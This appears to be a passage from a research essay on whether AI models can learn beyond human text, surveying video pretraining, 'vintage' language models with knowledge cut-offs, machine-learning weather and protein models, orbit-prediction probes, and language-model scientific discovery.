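Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, measured reasoning more directly. They took a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it on seven million video clips without any text, having it predict a numerical summary of each next patch. They then trained it on images paired with text, and gave an identical model only this last step. Across 14 text tests, including mathematics and general knowledge, the averages were:

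| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original language model | 51.4% |
| After image-and-text training | 48.0% |
| After video, then image-and-text training | 48.9% |

Training on video seems to have slightly reduced the damage done by the last step, but even this is doubtful. The model trained on video scored 5.5 points higher on one set of hard reasoning tasks, but two runs of the last step from the same starting point had differed by 11.7 points. Video training did raise the average score on ten image tests by 5.1 points, with almost all of that gain coming in the first 30 percent of the training.

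Hwang and colleagues sampled only one video frame every five seconds. A cup knocked off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so their model could hardly have learned how things fall. The experiment is therefore a weak test of LeCun's idea that physical understanding supports thought in general, and a larger model trained on more frequent frames might give a different result.

The clearest gain in text reasoning came from training on images of document pages. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026), models trained this way did better on text-only science questions than models trained on text extracted from the same pages. Extraction loses information such as the layout of equations and diagrams. People wrote those pages, though, so the images capture human work more fully but don't add a new source of knowledge.

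### How much of a video comes from people

People decide what to film, and their choices shape what a model learns. Nearly a third of V-JEPA 2's training samples came from YouTube tutorials. Its developers also selected scenes from a larger YouTube collection that resembled existing collections of people doing things, partly to remove cartoons. Veo 3 separated objects from their background better when prompted to use a green backdrop than a white one, probably because film crews use green screens.

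If a basketball player lands a trick shot once in 200 attempts and uploads only that one, a model trained on such videos will predict that trick shots go in. It has learned from the uploader's choice of what to show, much as a language model learns common errors from the people who wrote its training text.

The motion of objects is the part of a video that human opinion doesn't affect, provided that nobody has animated or edited it. Gravity bends a ball's path in the same way whatever the player believes, and a flat-earther's film of a departing ship would still show the hull disappearing before the mast.

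Predicting what people do in a video does not escape the imitation ceiling in the same way, because a model that predicts human habits is still imitating. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on cooking videos, where it had to predict the action that would begin one second later. The right action was among its five guesses 39.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent for the best earlier system, which used a language model eight times as large. But the footage also shows results that a recipe usually doesn't, such as whether the sauce curdled. Video therefore partly addresses Sutton's complaint that a language model never learns what happened next, though the results it records come from other people's actions and not the model's own.

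Ordinary video also captures only what is visible at everyday scales. It can't show a protein folding, and models that predict protein structures or the weather learn from measurements made by scientific instruments instead.

### The case that text is enough

Sceptics reply that abstract reasoning may not need sensory data, and their most obvious evidence is blind people. A commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post, argues that any chart comparing human sensory data with a model's training data should include blind and deafblind people. By LeCun's calculation, a child blind from birth receives no data through the optic nerve, yet blind people can become mathematicians. Blind children still learn through touch, hearing and movement, so their example is evidence against the importance of sight, but not of sensory experience in general.

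Text also contains a lot of information about the visible world. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) examines the knowledge useful for vision that language models learn before they see any images. More of the relevant text did not always help. In one example about how colours look under different lighting, the model with 25 percent of such text answered correctly, while those with more answered incorrectly.

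Some apparent successes with video may also depend on language. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) tested 17 models on questions from video tests without the videos, to find out how far they could get by reasoning about the words alone. Hwang and colleagues used one of the same tests, along with three others, to measure video understanding.

The sceptics' best evidence is that language models proved the theorems of 2026. Nobody has shown that video would have made those proofs easier. LeCun's examples of failure involve physical abilities. He points out that there are still no fully self-driving cars or household robots, and that no machine can do what a house cat can. Both sides may be right about the abilities they have in mind, since a model could learn nearly everything that mathematics requires from text and still be unable to clear a table.

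### The bets in 2026

Investors are backing both ways of learning from video. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, and that new papers from LeCun's circle supported the JEPA approach but found current models brittle. LeCun expects the first uses to be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines.

World Labs, computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, is pursuing generative models. In September 2026 it announced one trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model can generate up to a minute of video from a few images while a user steers the camera, and it can reconstruct real places in 3D. The company says the model's performance keeps improving with more training compute.

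Neither World Labs nor AMI has an obvious product yet. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes World Labs' public projects as closer to demonstrations than focused products. In the same report, Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models and helped build V-JEPA 2, said that AMI was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its plans.

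## Learning from scientific measurements

Scientists have measured many things that cameras can't film and that no one has explained in writing. These measurements bear directly on the Knowledge claim, which says that discoveries are not in the text. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent without real-world data will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They imagined agents trained only on the thought of past centuries, and researchers have now built rough versions of them.

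### Models with a cut-off date

A "vintage" language model learns only from text written before a chosen date. Such models are useful because a modern model has already read about every famous discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this matters. Its researchers gave a modern model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. They then replaced every identifying name but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data:

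| Right answers (guessing gives 50%) | Names given | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

The model still did well on relativity after the renaming because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. It also did well on the invented episodes until the renaming. It cannot have remembered those from history books, so the original names probably carried other clues too. With 12 trials per episode, only the overall difference is reliable.

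In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, the largest vintage model described so far. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a model with the same design on modern web text. The modern model did better on standard tests, but about half of its lead disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

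Levine and colleagues used programming to test talkie on something that none of the writers of its training text knew. They put several short programs in the prompt as examples and gave the model 100 tries at each new problem. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that undoes it. It correctly changed a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were either one line long or small edits of an example, and the modern twin did far better. Still, the vintage models' scores rose slowly with size, so their ability was not limited to repeating what the text reported.

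They also measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But it is hard to tell from such a curve how much of the future a model can anticipate. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model whose training text ends in 1840 on official histories of the years before and after that date. In chapters by a single historian, the model's surprise relative to a modern model's was about 40 percent higher for 1841–1874 than for 1736–1820. Surprise also rose by 9 to 20 percent for several other models trained on older text, including one whose training text contained the history itself.

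### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a harder test in February 2026. Developers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This mostly tests invention, because one of the important measurements had already been published. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. If a model failed, the reason would be closer to the one Zahavy gives, that language models cannot invent new premises, than to a lack of data.

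Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained only on text from before 1900. According to Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in the Chinese-language article *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?*, Hla gave the model the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity, and described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Most of its answers were failures that sounded like physics but didn't follow from the observations.

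This is only weak evidence for the Knowledge claim, because vintage models are poor versions of the agent that Silver and Sutton imagined. Even talkie was trained on only about a fifty-eighth as much text as Llama 3.1. Much of that text came from error-filled machine transcriptions. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was 30 percent as efficient as training on copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70 percent.

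*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers another sign that vintage models are weak at writing rather than at learning about their period. Its 866 questions call for answers suited to a particular time and place between 1831 and 1930. Talkie assigned better probabilities to the authentic answers than a modern model with 72 billion parameters did. When models had to write the answers themselves, commercial models outperformed all the vintage ones.

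A success would also be hard to trust, because later knowledge leaks into the training text. A library may list a modern reprint under its original date, or an old book may carry a new introduction. Transcription programs sometimes insert modern facts. An earlier version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains information about Germany's division after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues also used Claude to judge talkie's answers in post-training, which shaped talkie's behaviour.

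*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a systematic check for later text that had leaked into a model's training data. The researchers asked their model, TypewriterLM, about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests a leak, but a wrong answer doesn't rule one out, since a model may have read about an event without being able to recall it.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests avoiding leaks altogether by creating artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether a model can find simple theories in them. If models passed such tests but produced nothing comparable in real physics, the reason might be that the remaining theories are too complicated, or impossible to test with any experiment people can afford.

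Modern models also do worse on unfamiliar science. *InquiTree* (2026) tested research agents on tasks drawn from 30 papers, and the agents struggled with those from papers published after their training data ended. Publication dates are an imperfect guide to what a model was trained on, because companies disclose little about their data. The test also predates the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026.

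### Forecasting the weather from records

Machine-learning weather models learn from measurements rather than explanations. Conventional forecasting uses a supercomputer to solve the equations for moving air and heat step by step. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, contains no such equations. It was trained on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a European archive that reconstructs the state of the atmosphere hour by hour.

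GraphCast takes the weather at two moments six hours apart and predicts the weather six hours later. It represents the weather as 227 numbers, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for each of about a million points on the globe. It then feeds each prediction back in as input, so 40 steps produce a ten-day forecast. This takes under a minute on one specialised chip.

Google DeepMind compared GraphCast with the best single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which used physical equations. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and time ahead. Its errors were 7 to 14 percent smaller on a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns.

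GraphCast makes one best guess that averages over possible outcomes, so its forecasts blur as they extend further ahead. GenCast, from 2024, uses diffusion to produce many sharp possible futures. It beat the European Centre's set of forecasts on 97 percent of 1,320 targets. In February 2025 the Centre began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one and reported gains of up to 20 percent on some measures.

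These models forecast better than any program that people wrote by hand, but they still depend on human theory. ERA5 fills the gaps between observations with a physics-based model, and AIFS still needs such a model to work out the weather at the start of each forecast. ERA5 also contains real observations that correct the theory where it is wrong, so a model trained on it can learn more than the equations.

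Models that learn from measurements are weak on rare events. In 2025 a University of Chicago team removed all category 3 to 5 hurricanes and typhoons from a weather model's training data. The model could no longer forecast category 5 storms and predicted weaker ones instead. When the team removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there. It had evidently learned something general from strong storms elsewhere, but it could not infer how strong storms behave from weak ones. The equations of air flow don't have this problem, because they apply to storms of any strength.

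### Proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could measure a shape in the laboratory, though this often took months or years, but nobody could state a rule for deriving it from the chain. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict shapes by training on a public archive of roughly 170,000 measured ones.

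AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often comes with a compensating change in the other, so pairs that tend to change together are probably close in the folded chain. Biologists already used this clue, but they lacked a way to combine thousands of such weak clues into exact positions. In a 2020 contest to predict newly measured shapes that the organisers had withheld, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100. A score of around 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

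Other biological models resemble language models more closely. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from genomes across the tree of life. The training data had no labels showing which sequences were healthy. However, organisms with a badly broken gene rarely leave descendants, so damaging sequences are rare in the data, and the model learned to give them low probabilities. It can therefore help tell harmful mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1 from harmless ones.

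ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, learned from the sequences, shapes and functions of billions of proteins. Its developers used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58 percent of its sequence with the closest known one, and the protein glowed in the laboratory. ESM3 learns by imitation, as a language model does, but it imitates the products of evolution, so any limit from imitation would not be set by human ability.

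A model can predict protein shapes accurately without learning the forces that produce them. AlphaFold 3, a later version, also predicts where a small molecule attaches to a protein. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill altered the amino acids that hold such a molecule in place, so that it should no longer bind. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models often put the molecule in the same spot anyway. Their predictions seem to have relied partly on similar proteins in the training data that had a molecule there.

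### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested prediction without understanding on a problem whose right answer is certain. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton then found the law of gravity that explains the ellipses and applies to much else:

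F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r².

Under Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², the force F between two bodies grows with their masses, m₁ and m₂, and shrinks with the square of the distance r between them. G is a constant. The question was whether a model that had learned to predict orbits as well as Kepler would also find Newton's law.

The researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting stars and encoded the positions as 20 billion tokens. They then trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions in solar systems outside its training data.

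They then looked for the law with a test they call an inductive bias probe. The idea is that people reveal what they believe by how they extend a small amount of information. Someone who continues 2, 4, 8 with 16 is thinking of doubling, while someone who continues with 14 is thinking of gaps that grow by two. So they gave the network a little data on a new task and studied how it filled in the rest.

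In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities at one moment, which Vafa and colleagues call the state, determine everything that happens next. They made 100 small data sets, each giving a number for every point on an orbit, calculated from the state by a simple formula. They trained the network further on each set and then had it predict the numbers for other orbits. If the network had organised its knowledge around the state, its predictions would have been similar for points with similar states. Instead, they often differed between points with very similar states, and were often similar for points whose states were very different.

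In another test, they trained the network further to predict the strength of the gravitational force in 10,000 solar systems. A search program then looked for a formula that matched its predictions. On five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One depended only on the mass of one body, not on the distance between the planet and its star. When the program used predictions from a comparison model that received the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

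Vafa and colleagues similarly found that some networks that predicted legal moves well in the board game Othello could not reliably reconstruct the board. The boards they produced often allowed the same moves as the real ones, however. These networks had learned about as much of the board as predicting the next move required.

Predicting the orbits in Vafa and colleagues' data may also not have required Newton's law. They left out the planets' pull on one another because it is tiny compared with the star's, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse and representing forces would not have improved a network's predictions. This shortcut can fail on real measurements. Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and in 1846 astronomers used Newton's law to work out where an unseen planet must be pulling on it, which led them to Neptune. A network that only fitted ellipses would not have given them a reason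 to look for another planet.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network instead. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together in space. Even after training, its internal map of space was too poor for it to learn a law that depends on distance.

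Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added random noise to the positions in training, which taught the networks to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could see. Two are enough for Newton's law, because the difference between them gives the velocity. The researchers checked how well they could read various quantities from the network's internal activity, where 1 is a perfect match:

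| | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Network that sees 2 past positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Network that sees 100 past positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the short view had learned something close to Newton's forces, while the one with the long view had learned Kepler's ellipses. The ellipses gave better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to 100 points averages out the noise. So training on prediction alone would favour the network with the long view, even though it had not learned the underlying law.

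This partly answers Vafa and colleagues by showing that a general-purpose network can represent gravity. But the researchers limited its input to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more, and they also knew to look for force. A network may not use a quantity on new problems even if someone can read that quantity from its activity, which is why Vafa and colleagues preferred to test how a network extrapolates from new data. Liu and colleagues did not report running that test on their network. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa asks only whether models have moved from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they ever can.

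### Bringing measurements into language models

Models trained on measurements are narrow. GraphCast cannot discuss the weather, and AlphaFold cannot suggest which protein a drug should target. I know of no evidence that training on weather or protein data makes a model better at reasoning in general.

One way to join the two kinds of model is to turn measurements into text. In October 2025 Google and Yale University described C2S-Scale, an ordinary language model they had trained further on measurements of gene activity in single cells, written as lists of gene names in order of activity. The model predicted that silmitasertib, an existing drug, would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only when a small amount of interferon, an immune signal, was present. Laboratory tests confirmed the effect in a type of cell absent from the training data, with an increase of about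 50 percent. This was a real discovery, but it was one success in choosing among thousands of known drugs.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of data makes such discoveries more likely. Their theory starts from a method for estimating how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 are the only one of their species in the notes, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20 percent. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how much probability a well-calibrated model should give to statements it has never seen.

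Discoveries are among those unseen statements, but so are falsehoods. If the plausible unseen statements that a model produces are true with probability γ, then

discoveries ÷ falsehoods = γ ÷ (1 − γ).

When one in four of the model's plausible statements is true, it produces three falsehoods for every discovery. Better calibration does not remove the falsehoods, because the existing data are not enough to determine which statements are true.

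The researchers tested this by training language models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and DNA changes that would produce a particular pattern of gene activity. They counted an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cut-off. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more discoveries in two families of models. The effect weakened with repeated training, which made the models' probabilities less accurate. Once-only facts from one science also helped in another when combined with data from the target field. This is a limited form of transfer between sciences, and the test did not measure general reasoning.

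Someone still has to separate the discoveries from the falsehoods. Zhang Jiaxin reports that several research groups are building automated laboratories in which an AI system plans experiments, robots carry them out and the system revises its hypotheses. These laboratories resemble the science agent that Silver and Sutton describe, which could operate a telescope or a robotic arm and learn from the results.

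In 2023, A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists disputed whether any were new, partly because they thought the software had misinterpreted the measurements. A reward from an experiment is therefore only as reliable as the instruments and the software that interprets their data, whereas a proof checker leaves little room for such mistakes.

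Laboratories also produce far fewer outcomes to learn from than games do. A-Lab attempted about three and a half compounds a day, while AlphaGo Zero played more than a million and a half games a day against itself. A system that learns from physical experiments must choose each one carefully, so it needs a good idea beforehand of what is likely to work. At present most of that knowledge comes from text people have written and measurements they have already made.
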